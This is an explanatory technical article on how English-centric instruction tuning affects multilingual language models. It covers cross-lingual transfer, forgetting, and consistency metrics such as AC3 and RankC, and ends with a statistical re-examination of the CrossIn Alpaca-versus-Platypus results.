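# English-Centric Instruction Tuning: Accuracy Gains and the Forgetting of Knowledge in Other Languages

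## What is English-centric instruction tuning, and why might it affect other languages?

English-centric instruction tuning teaches a language model to follow instructions using examples that are wholly or mostly in English. Each example pairs a question or request with a good answer. Large models can already read and write many languages before this training starts, but someone who uses the finished model in Vietnamese or Swahili relies on behaviour it learned mainly from English. This often works well, but the model may answer the same question differently in different languages, reply in English to a person who wrote in Thai, or fail on questions it used to get right.

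### From raw text to an assistant

Training starts with pretraining. The model reads part of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a token is a word or a fragment of one). An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that came next in the text becomes slightly more probable. Repeating this a very large number of times produces a base model. A base model can continue a recipe or a news story, but if it is given a question, it may well continue with more questions instead of an answer.

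The text comes in many languages, in very unequal amounts. An example mix in *TokEval* (2026), a test suite for software that splits text into tokens, is 36.9% English web pages and 33.4% text in 30 other languages. The rest is mathematics and code. Among the 30 languages, Russian has 266 times as much text as Tamil.

Post-training is all training after the base model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the Allen Institute for AI's unusually full account of its own process, describes a typical order of stages: instruction tuning, then preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and is rewarded for what works. Post-training is short compared with base training, which took 47 of the roughly 56 days the team spent on its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Not every developer uses every stage. *Nemotron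 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a small assistant built from an existing chat model by reinforcement learning alone, because a trial of fine-tuning on given answers had made the model worse at conversation.

Most of the experiments on other languages use one or more of three methods.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a pretrained model further to reproduce given answers. It uses the same next-token prediction as pretraining, but on pairs of prompts and responses (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). Instruction tuning is one use of SFT.

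LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a way to fine-tune a model with fewer computing resources. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices that correct their output. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers (16.8 million), a developer might train two thin matrices with 131,000 numbers in total. The correction applies to every input, whatever its language, so the model's behaviour in Vietnamese can change even though the original weights stay fixed.

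Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that scores each sampled answer against the others in its group. In *GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026), the model wrote eight answers to each problem and earned a reward for each correct one. If two of the eight are right, training makes those two more likely and the other six less likely.

### Why the later data is mostly English

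*Multi-SFT* (Baiamonte, Zeinalipour et al., 2026) describes existing SFT datasets as overwhelmingly English-centric, and *English is Not All You Need* (Dhaliwal, Chaurasia et al., 2026) describes post-training in general in much the same way. In Olmo 3's instruction-tuning data, for example, the one source labelled multilingual supplies 99,987 of 2,152,112 prompts, about 4.6%. This is only a rough measure of the non-English share, since other sources in the mix may contain some non-English text, and it may not be typical of other projects, since Olmo has always been English-oriented.

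Part of the reason is that only a few other languages, including Chinese, French, German and Spanish, have enough high-quality text to train a language model, according to *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025). Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe a similar gap for instruction data in *CrossIn*, with the English sets being both the most plentiful and the best. Licensing further limits the supply, because many datasets contain answers generated by commercial models, whose terms of service often forbid using their output to train competitors. Baiamonte and colleagues considered 59 datasets, leaving aside mathematics and code, and had to exclude 45 because of their licensing or provenance. Even a team that only wants to translate existing English data can therefore use much less of it than it might expect.

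The obvious remedy is to translate the training data, which is hardest for mathematics and code. A worked solution mixes prose with formulas, variable names and program text, and only the prose must change. The checking instructions in *PluraMath* (2026), a multilingual mathematics benchmark, call for at least one native speaker per language, preferably two, to check the terminology, restore any formula that the translation altered, and repair lines where a missing symbol has broken the typesetting code. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports quality problems with translating training examples line by line. The company switched to translating each example whole, and ablations on Japanese data showed significant improvements.

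Undetected errors can have large effects. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) re-examined a translated mathematics benchmark and found that correcting the data and the rule for extracting the final answer raised the French score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 82.4% to 98.8%. The benchmark is test data, but there is no evidence that training data translated the same way would have fewer errors.

The cost of computing is a weaker reason to rely on English data than it used to be. In the setup of *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026), translating a billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers took about 750 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip. That comes to around $1,500 at the price of $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues use. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports even less computing time for translating general text into Indian languages,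 at 335 GPU-hours per billion English tokens before quality checks. People who can judge the results are probably scarcer than computing power. Some material also doesn't work in translation at all. Baiamonte and colleagues generated new conversations, safety examples and instructions with formal constraints in each language, and annotators still gave poor ratings to 28% of the Italian constraint examples.

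### One set of weights for every language

A multilingual model processes text in every language through the same layers of weights, and the languages share much of the computation in those layers.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on five languages, with English making up 20% to 90% of the text. They broke the models' internal activity into features (recurring patterns that respond to particular inputs) and measured how evenly each feature responded across the five languages. In their 12-layer models, features in the early and late layers tended to favour particular languages, while those in the middle layers responded to many. The pattern appeared even in a model trained without English. Consistent with this, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that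 a larger model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, has hundreds of neurons that track which language a prompt is in, and tens that track the meaning of a word regardless of language. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports that some neurons move a model's internal state between a shared space of meanings and a space specific to one language.

Cross-lingual transfer, in which training in one language improves performance in another, is possible because languages share parts of the model. If an English exercise strengthens the middle-layer computations for multiplication, the model also improves on Swahili questions that use them. Dobler and colleagues measured this transfer with GRPO on reasoning puzzles. Averaged over nine models, training on English alone raised accuracy by 25.9 percentage points in English and 17.3 in Swahili. Training on Swahili raised Swahili accuracy by 32.2 points, so training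 on English produced just over half that gain.

Sharing weights also exposes every language to damage. When new training changes weights that an old skill depended on, that skill can deteriorate, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The idea goes back at least to a 1989 paper by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen on "catastrophic interference" in neural networks. Training in languages other than English can cause it too. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026) describes a Hebrew model whose pretraining mix kept 25% English text, partly to limit catastrophic forgetting.

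### One English example, step by step

Suppose the training set contains the question "A box holds 4 pencils. How many pencils are in 3 boxes?" with the answer "There are 12 pencils." At the first word of the answer the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Say it gives 0.6 to "There" and 0.01 to "Có", which is how a Vietnamese answer might begin. (The numbers are invented.)

The loss, a measure of error, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the given token, here −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51. The training algorithm calculates how the loss would change with each token's score. For the given token, the derivative is its probability minus one, or −0.4. For any other token, it is the token's probability, so "Có" gets +0.01. The algorithm moves against the derivative, so it pushes "There" up with a strength of 0.4 and "Có" down with a strength of 0.01. The push against "Có" is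 tiny, and it is reasonable because the question was in English. But over many thousands of English answers, such pushes could add up to a general tendency to start in English, if the weights they change also affect how the model answers Vietnamese questions.

The algorithm then traces the error back through all the layers and changes each weight a little. Writing θ for the weights, η for the step size and L_en for the loss on the English example, plain gradient descent computes:

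θ_new = θ − η ∇L_en(θ)

The gradient ∇L_en is the list of derivatives of the loss, one for each weight. Now take the same pencil question in Vietnamese, with loss L_vi. For a small step, its loss after the update is approximately:

L_vi(θ_new) ≈ L_vi(θ) − η ∇L_vi(θ) · ∇L_en(θ)

The dot product at the end determines how this step affects the Vietnamese loss. If the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, the dot product is positive and the Vietnamese loss falls, which is transfer. If they point in opposing directions, the loss rises. If they are unrelated, the loss barely changes.

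But L_vi occurs only in the second formula, and the algorithm never computes it. Training does not distinguish between two updates that lower the English loss equally, even if one of them makes the model much worse at Swahili. GRPO on English problems has the same limitation, because it gives no rewards for answers to Swahili problems. Lin and colleagues point out that in pretraining, the model saw several languages in each round of updates, which encouraged it to share features among them. They say that English-only tuning does not fully retain this ability.

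English-centric instruction tuning may weaken a model's other languages even if nothing in the training rewards losing them. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of forgetting in small models that were pretrained on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned on text that used only some of its rules. Its hypothesis is that the average gradient neither impairs nor conserves the model's representation of the unused rules, but small differences between batches move the weights randomly, and these movements accumulate until the representation degrades. Tests in the artificial grammar support this account, and a small English-French model tuned only on English showed a similar delayed decline. If the same holds in large models, a language such as Swahili degrades because the tuning does nothing to maintain it, and the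 amount of loss should depend on how long the training lasts and how large its steps are.

### History: mBERT in 2020

The concern predates today's chatbots. Researchers used mBERT, a multilingual version of Google's BERT with 110 million parameters, mainly to classify text. They usually fine-tuned it on labelled English examples, kept the version that scored best in English, and applied that version to other languages.

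Keung, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Use English Dev*, tested the assumption behind the recipe. They saved a copy of the model after every 2% of the training data and drew pairs of copies whose accuracy in the target language differed by at least half a point. They then checked whether English accuracy had moved in the same direction. On a document-classification task, it had in 59% of pairs for Spanish but only 42% for Japanese. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the figure was 44% for Swahili, 42% for Vietnamese, 35% for Turkish and also below half for Hindi. In all of these languages except Spanish, a gain in English accuracy came with a loss more often than with a gain. Noise in the test is an unlikely explanation, since accuracy on a separate set of Japanese examples moved with the Japanese test score in 98% of pairs.

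Keung and colleagues believed this was a form of catastrophic forgetting, but they measured only accuracy and did not examine whether the weights still encoded the knowledge. The study is evidence that English-only tuning can reduce accuracy in other languages, but a small classifier from 2020 is a poor guide to the size of the effect in a current model.

### Three possible losses

"Getting worse in other languages" can mean three things. One is that the model's answers differ between languages, as when it answers the same question with one city in English and another in Vietnamese. Cross-lingual consistency measures how often the answers match, whether right or wrong, so a model that gives the same wrong answers in every language counts as perfectly consistent.

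Another problem is answering in the wrong language. *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) illustrates this with a mathematics problem posed in six languages, each time with an instruction to reason entirely in that language. The released model switched to English for three of them. A test that checks only the final answer cannot detect the switch, because the number 12 is written the same way in all six languages. Language adherence, meaning how often the model reasons or answers in the requested language, therefore has to be measured separately.

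Lost knowledge, or forgetting in the strict sense, occurs when a model answers a question correctly before a stage of training and incorrectly after it. An average score can hide these losses. If Swahili accuracy on 100 questions rises from 50% to 52%, the model may have gained twelve correct answers and lost ten.

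## How are accuracy, consistency and forgetting measured across languages?

Accuracy is the simplest of the three to measure. A tester gives the model questions with known answers and counts how many it gets right in each language. To measure consistency, the tester also needs parallel questions, meaning the same questions in every language, and a way to decide whether an answer in Vietnamese matches one in Spanish. If the questions are multiple choice, a program can match answers just by comparing letters.

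### Three parallel tests

In *SeaEval for Multilingual Foundation Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced two tests of this kind. Cross-MMLU takes its questions from MMLU, a widely used English exam-style benchmark, and Cross-LogiQA takes logic puzzles from the LogiQA 2.0 dataset. Both cover English, Chinese, Indonesian, Spanish, Vietnamese, Malay and Filipino. Where a question had no version in some language, the team translated it with Google Translate and had native speakers correct it. They chose questions whose answers should be the same everywhere. One asks which colour of light bends more than green in a prism. ChatGPT correctly answered blue in English, but it answered red in Chinese and Spanish, and "none of them" in Indonesian.

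Both tests are small, with 150 and 176 questions per language. At 150 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so a gap of a few points between two models may be noise. Lin and colleagues built a larger test, Cross-XQuAD, with 1,190 reading-comprehension questions in English, Chinese, Spanish and Vietnamese. In the original dataset, XQuAD, the model must copy the answer from a passage. The team had ChatGPT write three wrong options for each question, using words from the passage where possible so that simple text matching would not reveal the answer. ChatGPT then produced the other language versions using the translated passages, and people reviewed every item.

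### The consistency score and AC3

Take a set S of languages, say English, Chinese and Spanish. M(S) is the share of questions on which the model picks the same option in every language of the set. The consistency score averages M over all sets of s languages out of the L languages in the test:

Consistency_s = Σ M(S) / C(L, s)

Here C(L, s) is the number of such sets. Both teams use s = 3 by default, so four languages give four sets and seven languages give 35.

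A small invented example has four questions in four languages:

| Question | Correct | English | Chinese | Spanish | Vietnamese | Sets of three that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | A | 4 of 4 |
| 2 | B | B | B | B | C | 1 of 4 |
| 3 | C | D | D | D | D | 4 of 4 |
| 4 | D | D | A | A | B | 0 of 4 |

Consistency is (4 + 1 + 4 + 0) / 16, or 56.25%. The model gets 8 of the 16 answers right, so its accuracy is 50%. Question 3 adds as much to consistency as question 1, although all four of its answers are wrong. On question 2, a different answer in just one language reduces the score from 4 to 1.

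The choice of s changes the result. The same answers score 66.7% with s = 2 and 50% with s = 4. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4's score fell from 75% to 64% when they raised s to six. *MuBench* (2025) covers 61 languages but compares them two at a time (s = 2), which is lenient. Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless s and the languages match.

AC3 combines accuracy and consistency in one number, their harmonic mean:

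AC3 = 2 × accuracy × consistency / (accuracy + consistency)

In the example it is 52.9%. A harmonic mean is closer to the lower of its two inputs than an ordinary average is. A model with 90% accuracy and 10% consistency gets an AC3 of 18, while the ordinary average would be 50.

### Agreement without knowledge

A model that always picks option A has an accuracy of 25% and a consistency of 100% if the correct answers are spread evenly across the four positions and the options come in the same order in every language. Its AC3 is then 2 × 25 × 100 / 125 = 40.

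This is higher than the AC3 of some real models. Lin and colleagues measured 49.0% accuracy and 26.2% consistency for Mistral-7B-Instruct on Cross-MMLU, which gives an AC3 of 34.1. A model that ignores the questions therefore scores higher than one that answers about half of them correctly, so AC3 is hard to interpret without the accuracy and consistency figures.

No serious model always answers A, but some have a weaker form of this bias. Wang and colleagues found that some models' scores changed when the options were reordered, and they now shuffle the order where they can. Shuffling does not fully solve the problem if every language gets the same order, as in the four published versions of the prism question. Shuffling each language separately, and comparing the content of the answers instead of the letters, would expose the always-A model, because its agreement across three languages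 would drop to 1/16, or 6.25%.

Another solution is to correct for chance. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) adapts Fleiss's kappa, a statistic for agreement between human raters. Kappa is (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e), where P_o is the observed agreement between pairs of languages and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the model picks each option overall. In the four-question example, P_o is 0.67, P_e is 0.30 and kappa is 0.52. For the always-A model, P_o and P_e are both 1, which makes the fraction undefined, so the paper sets kappa to 0. It also treats each unusable answer as its own category, so two unusable answers never count as agreement.

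Even without position bias, a model's accuracy can be much higher than its consistency, and a less accurate model can be more consistent than a more accurate one. Resck and colleagues point out that a model could score 60% in each of two languages but fail on entirely different questions, so its answers would match on only 20% of all the questions. BLOOMZ had the lowest overall accuracy of the models that Wang and colleagues compared on Cross-MMLU, but its consistency was 54%, compared with 47% for ChatGPT.

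More often the two rise together, because there is only one way to be right. Suppose a model has accuracy a in each of three languages, its errors in one language are independent of its errors in the others, and it spreads them evenly over three wrong options. All three answers are right with probability a³. All three land on one particular wrong option with probability ((1−a)/3)³, and there are three wrong options, so the expected agreement is:

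a³ + 3((1−a)/3)³

This is 13.9% at an accuracy of 50%, 34.6% at 70% and 72.9% at 90%. A model that improved from 70% to 90% would more than double its consistency, even if its languages had nothing to do with each other. The formula gives a rough baseline for the scores that Lin and colleagues report:

| Model and test | Accuracy | Expected from independent errors | Measured consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
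| ChatGPT-3.5, Cross-XQuAD | 90.6% | 74.4% | 83.7% |
| ChatGPT-3.5, Cross-MMLU | 66.8% | 30.2% | 51.8% |
| ChatGPT-3.5, Cross-LogiQA | 53.3% | 16.3% | 40.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Cross-MMLU | 49.0% | 13.2% | 26.2% |

ChatGPT-3.5 looks much more consistent on Cross-XQuAD than on Cross-LogiQA, but its margin over the baseline is smaller there, at 9 points against 24.

The margin does not measure shared knowledge alone, because some questions are easier than others in every language. For example, a model might learn the answers to the same easy half of the questions separately in each language and guess at the rest. Its accuracy would be 62.5%, and it would agree across three languages on 53% of questions, while the formula predicts 25%. The extra 28 percentage points come entirely from the same questions being easy in every language.

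More consistency is also not always better. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of whether to tip in a restaurant, where the usual answer would be yes in English and no in Japanese. A model that gave the American answer in both languages would be consistent but wrong for the Japanese speaker.

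### RankC, and being right in every language

The scores so far use only the model's first choice. Two languages may share a first choice but differ on everything else, or their first choices may differ only because the model rates two options almost equally. *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, 2023) introduced RankC, which compares how the model ranks all the candidate answers by probability in two languages.

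For a question with N candidates, P@j is the share of the top j candidates that two languages have in common. The score for the question is a weighted sum:

Σ_j w_j × P@j, with w_j = e^(N−j) / Σ_k e^(N−k)

Each weight is about 2.7 times the next, so the top of the ranking counts most. RankC is the average score over all questions. In the team's example, the question is the original language of *The Godfather*. The model ranks Italian, English, Russian when asked in English, and Italian, Russian, English when asked in Spanish. The first choices match, so P@1 is 1. The top two have only Italian in common, so P@2 is 1/2. All three candidates are in both lists, so P@3 is 1. With weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the score is 0.88, although the first choice is wrong in both languages.

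A RankC of 60% does not mean that the model gives the same answer in both languages to 60% of questions. With ten candidates, two languages that agree on every first choice are guaranteed only about 63%, which Qi and colleagues count as high. Two unrelated rankings of N candidates share on average j/N of their top j, which gives a RankC of about 16% with ten candidates and 38% with four, so scores from tests with different numbers of candidates are hard to compare. The 2026 comparison by Qi and colleagues reports 39.0% for the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on BMLAMA, a set of factual questions with about ten candidates each, and 66.4% on a translated MMLU with four lettered options. Much of that difference could come from the format.

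A much stricter measure is the share of facts that the model gets right in every language. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) reports this share alongside RankC for multiple-choice questions in 12 languages. OLMo-2 7B had a RankC of 57.3% but answered only 1.7% of the facts (about 35 of 2,039) correctly in all 12 languages. Qwen-2.5 7B had a RankC of 62.4% and answered 5.3% correctly in all 12.

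Those shares are low partly because a fact counts only if the model gets it right in every language, so the share can never exceed the accuracy in the worst language. But 1.7% is still far more than we would expect if OLMo-2's answers in different languages were independent. Its average accuracy was 46.7% in nine of the languages and 37.5% in the other three, so it would then get under 0.01% of the facts right in all 12. The measure gives no credit for shared mistakes, but position bias can still inflate it. With a fixed option order, the always-A model would be right in every language on 25% of questions.

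### Can the model use a fact it learned in another language?

Suppose a model says in both English and Chinese that Alexandria is in Egypt. It may have learned the fact only from English text and be able to use it in Chinese, or it may have read it separately in each language. Consistency is the same in both cases, but only the first suggests that new knowledge in English will reach Chinese users.

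*Multilingual Pretraining and Instruction Tuning Improve Cross-Lingual Knowledge Alignment, But Only Shallowly* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a framework called CLiKA to separate the two. CLiKA measures performance, consistency and "conductivity", which is whether the model can retrieve in one language a fact it learned in another.

For performance and consistency they used real facts about cities and historical figures, in ten languages. Their consistency score differs from the one above: of the questions that a model gets right in, say, Chinese, it is the share that the model also gets right in English. For conductivity they needed facts that no model could have read before, so they invented 400 places and assigned them to 20 invented continents. One place is Tempest Hollow, in German Sturmhain, on the continent of Vividora. The test had three steps:

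1. They fine-tuned the model on translations of all the names, for example from English into German.
2. They trained it on the continent of every place in English, but of only half the places in German.
3. They asked in German about the other half.

To answer, the model has to connect the German name with what it learned in English. The score is the percentage of facts known in English that the model also gets right in German, minus 5 points to correct for guessing among 20 continents.

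The Llama 2 base model scored 96% on consistency in Chinese, but its conductivity from English to Chinese was only 1.5%. Across three chat models and nine languages, the highest conductivity was 13.5%, for BLOOMZ in French, and all three models scored zero in Hebrew and Chinese. Gao and colleagues conclude that the high consistency more likely comes from overlapping training data than from knowledge passing between languages.

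The low conductivity is better evidence for this than the high consistency. If answers in Chinese and English were independent, the consistency score would equal the model's accuracy in English, so a model that is good in English would get a high score automatically. But the test may understate conductivity, because the model has to translate both the place and the continent. When the team replaced continents with founding years in a small follow-up, conductivity rose to 26% for German but stayed at about 1% for Chinese. The model also learned the facts in a short fine-tuning run, mostly with LoRA, and might store them differently from facts that appeared many times in pretraining.

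Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) address that last objection in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. They continued pretraining an English model on Persian text, after deleting every sentence that mentioned the subjects of their test facts. Most of the facts that the model knew in English did not carry over to Persian. When the wrong answer options are random, a model can guess that someone with a Persian name was born in an Iranian city, which looks like transfer but requires no knowledge of the person. Apparent transfer was much lower when the wrong options were other Iranian cities. This is a hard case for transfer, because the model was small (572 million parameters) and Persian has a different script from English.

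Qi and colleagues (2023) got a more positive result for some languages when they edited the weights of BLOOM-3b so that its English output named Microsoft as Steve Jobs's employer, then tested it in other languages. The edited model ranked Microsoft above Apple in Spanish and Vietnamese, whose consistency with English (RankC) was about 50%, but not in Hungarian or Greek, where it was about 25%. Five other edits showed the same pattern, so consistency can carry some information about whether knowledge will spread to another language. But the names were written identically in every language, so the test lacked the translation step that made the places in CLiKA difficult.

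Another approach requires no training and uses facts that are likely to be known in only one language. The ECLeKTic dataset asks about subjects that have a Wikipedia article in one of its 12 languages and none in the others. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure knowledge transfer as the share of correct answers in languages other than the article's. This works on any finished model, but the model's training data may also have covered the subject in sources outside Wikipedia.

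### Forgetting, question by question

Consistency and conductivity describe a model at one moment, but measuring forgetting requires asking the same questions before and after a stage of training. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compare the answers one by one. Forgetting, F, is the share of questions whose answers go from right to wrong, and backward transfer, BT, is the share whose answers go from wrong to right. The change in accuracy is BT − F. They argue that the two should be counted separately because facts are not interchangeable. For example, remembering one US president does not make up for forgetting another.

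In multiple choice, some of these changes are luck. Suppose a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among k options. For every k − 1 wrong guesses there is on average one lucky one, so a model with accuracy a has a share of (1−a)/(k−1) lucky answers. A lucky answer that turns into a wrong one after training looks like forgetting. Harmon and colleagues therefore subtract the expected share of such cases, setting any negative result to zero:

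F_true = F − ((1−a_pre)/(k−1)) × (1−a_post)

The paper illustrates this with a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% on four-option questions. If the model gained no correct answers, raw forgetting is 10 points. The paper gives the corrected figure as "about 6%", but this appears to be a mistake, because the correction is (0.20/3) × 0.30 = 0.02, which leaves 8 points.

The correction is much larger at lower accuracy. In the earlier Swahili example, accuracy rose from 50% to 52%, with twelve answers gained and ten lost. If each of the 100 questions had four options, the expected number of lucky losses is (0.50/3) × 0.48 × 100 = 8, which leaves 2 points of forgetting. The correction for backward transfer is the same size and reduces it from 12 points to 4.

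Even this formula may overstate forgetting. It assumes that a lucky answer is no more likely than any other to be wrong the second time. But a model that guessed once will probably have to guess again, and a guess is wrong three times out of four. For example, a model that knows the same third of the questions before and after training and guesses at the rest scores 50% both times. About 12.5 of 100 answers go from right to wrong, and the formula removes 8.3, leaving 4.2 points that look like forgetting although the model has forgotten nothing. The formula can also understate forgetting, because a model that tends to repeat its guesses will change fewer answers by chance than the formula assumes.

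A model also cannot forget more than it knew. Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of answers a model knew rather than guessed as (k × a − 1)/(k − 1), where k is the number of answer options and a is accuracy. With four options, this share is 73% for a model with 80% accuracy, but only 7% for one with 30%. If a model starts at 80% in English and 30% in Swahili, a loss of 5 points is minor in English but is most of what it knew in Swahili. Comparing languages by raw forgetting would miss this difference and would tend to make the weakest languages look the safest.

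A model that answers a question correctly before training and incorrectly afterward may still hold the fact but fail to express it under the test's conditions. Harmon and colleagues saw this in models trained on programming problems, which sometimes replied with a number from the options when the test required a letter. The program that extracted the answers could then count a correct answer as forgotten.

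## What did the experiment that described the trade-off find?

The claim that English instruction tuning trades consistency for accuracy goes back to *CrossIn*, in which Lin and colleagues tuned the same base models on two English datasets, Alpaca and Platypus. They tested the tuned models in English, Chinese, Vietnamese and Spanish. On Cross-MMLU's exam questions, Mistral-7B got 38.8% right after tuning on Platypus and 36.2% after tuning on Alpaca. But its consistency, or how often its answers matched across languages, was 20.2% with Platypus and 43.5% with Alpaca.

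### Nine comparisons

The two datasets differ greatly in who wrote them and what they cover. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 instructions and answers from 175 written by people. Most are everyday requests with fairly short answers. *Platypus* (Lee, Hunter and Ruiz, 2023) selected about 25,000 questions, nearly all on science, mathematics, programming and logic, from 11 existing datasets. People wrote most of these questions, and many of the answers are worked solutions.

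Lin and colleagues tuned three base models on each dataset: Google's Gemma-2B, Mistral AI's Mistral-7B and Meta's LLaMA-3-8B. The numbers in the names give their approximate size in billions of weights. The training settings were the same throughout, with LoRA and a single pass through the data. With three tests, this gives nine pairs of results (all figures are percentages, and the changes are in percentage points):

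| Base model and test | Alpaca accuracy | Alpaca consistency | Platypus accuracy | Platypus consistency | Change in accuracy | Change in consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, Cross-XQuAD | 42.0 | 49.7 | 60.8 | 55.8 | +18.8 | +6.1 |
| Gemma-2B, Cross-MMLU | 36.0 | 59.8 | 36.5 | 29.7 | +0.5 | −30.1 |
| Gemma-2B, Cross-LogiQA | 28.3 | 63.8 | 36.4 | 47.9 | +8.1 | −15.9 |
| Mistral-7B, Cross-XQuAD | 62.2 | 52.9 | 61.1 | 33.2 | −1.1 | −19.7 |
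| Mistral-7B, Cross-MMLU | 36.2 | 43.5 | 38.8 | 20.2 | +2.6 | −23.3 |
| Mistral-7B, Cross-LogiQA | 35.7 | 33.8 | 47.9 | 29.8 | +12.2 | −4.0 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, Cross-XQuAD | 85.7 | 79.9 | 86.8 | 75.6 | +1.1 | −4.3 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, Cross-MMLU | 51.2 | 42.3 | 53.0 | 32.8 | +1.8 | −9.5 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, Cross-LogiQA | 42.3 | 40.2 | 56.5 | 48.2 | +14.2 | +8.0 |

In six of the nine pairs, Platypus gives higher accuracy and lower consistency than Alpaca. Platypus is better on both measures for Gemma on Cross-XQuAD and LLaMA-3 on Cross-LogiQA, and worse on both for Mistral on Cross-XQuAD. AC3, the combined score, is higher for Alpaca in five pairs and for Platypus in four, including all three on Cross-LogiQA.

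In the table, larger gains in accuracy tend to come with smaller losses of consistency, the opposite of what we might expect from a trade-off. On Cross-MMLU, Platypus adds an average of 1.6 points of accuracy and loses 21 points of consistency. On Cross-LogiQA, it adds 11.5 points of accuracy and loses only 4 of consistency. Across the nine pairs, the two changes have a correlation of +0.77. This doesn't rule out a trade-off, because higher accuracy automatically brings some extra agreement, which could mask a loss of consistency.

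Averaged over the tests, consistency falls by 13.3 points for Gemma and 15.7 for Mistral, but by 1.9 for LLaMA-3, the strongest of the three models. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but this difference is a reason to be cautious about applying the result to current models, which are far more capable than any of these.

### How much of this is noise?

Cross-MMLU has 150 questions per language and Cross-LogiQA has 176. A different selection of questions would have given somewhat different scores, and the standard error estimates how large such random differences typically are. For an accuracy p on n questions it is:

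SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Asking 150 Cross-MMLU questions in four languages gives 600 answers, but these are not independent, because a question that is hard in Chinese is probably hard in Spanish too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which treat all the versions of one question as a group. The effective sample size is normally between 150, if a model always gets every version of a question right or every version wrong, and 600, if its results on the versions are unrelated. On a multilingual mathematics test, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.62 points, compared with 0.86 from the simple formula.

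For Mistral on Cross-MMLU, each accuracy score has a standard error of 2 to 4 points. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which gives 2.8 to 5.6 points. Mistral's accuracy gain of 2.6 points is smaller than the lower figure, so it could easily be noise. So could the smaller gains on this test for Gemma (0.5 points) and LLaMA-3 (1.8 points).

The headline example, Mistral, shows a real loss of consistency but no reliable gain in accuracy. Its consistency score fell by 23.3 points, with a 95% interval from about 13 to 34 points. The same formula gives an upper limit of 5.2 points for the standard error of that difference, and the fall is 4.5 times as large.

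On Cross-LogiQA the situation is almost reversed. The accuracy gains for Mistral (12.2) and LLaMA-3 (14.2) are more than twice the standard error even on the pessimistic assumption. But the changes in their consistency, −4.0 and +8.0, are within 1.6 standard errors of zero. Cross-XQuAD is much larger, and there Mistral's consistency falls by about ten standard errors while its accuracy barely moves. LLaMA-3's consistency falls by 2.5 standard errors, and its accuracy gain of 1.1 points is unclear. (These errors may be too small, because several questions in this test share a passage.)

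Of the six pairs that fit the trade-off, only Gemma on Cross-LogiQA shows changes that are both distinguishable from noise. Even there, the accuracy gain is between 1.6 and 3.3 standard errors.

These estimates are rough. Miller recommends comparing two models question by question, which usually gives smaller errors because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. That requires the individual answers, and with them LLaMA-3 on Cross-XQuAD might also qualify. However, none of these figures accounts for differences between training runs, and the table has only one score for each combination. Generating answers by random sampling can also add noise. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for such calculations, the scores of one model tested twice this way can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

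### Agreement on wrong answers

The one remaining pair starts from Gemma tuned on Alpaca, which answered 28.3% of the Cross-LogiQA questions correctly. Guessing among four options would give 25%, and with 176 questions the difference could be luck. Yet its consistency was 63.8%, the highest of any tuned model in the table on this test and well above the 40.5% of ChatGPT-3.5, which was much more accurate.

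Knowledge of the right answers can't explain all of this agreement. The three languages agree on a right answer only when all three are right, which can't happen more often than their average accuracy of 28.3%. At least 35.5 of the 63.8 points of agreement must therefore be on wrong answers.

The most likely explanation is that the model favoured the same letter in every language, a weaker form of always answering A. This is an inference, since the paper does not report which letters the model chose, but it fits the numbers. A model that ignored the questions, picked B 86% of the time in each language and spread its other answers evenly would have an accuracy of about 25% and a consistency of about 64%. Wang and colleagues also found that smaller models were especially likely to rely on the position of the options, and Gemma is the smallest of the three.

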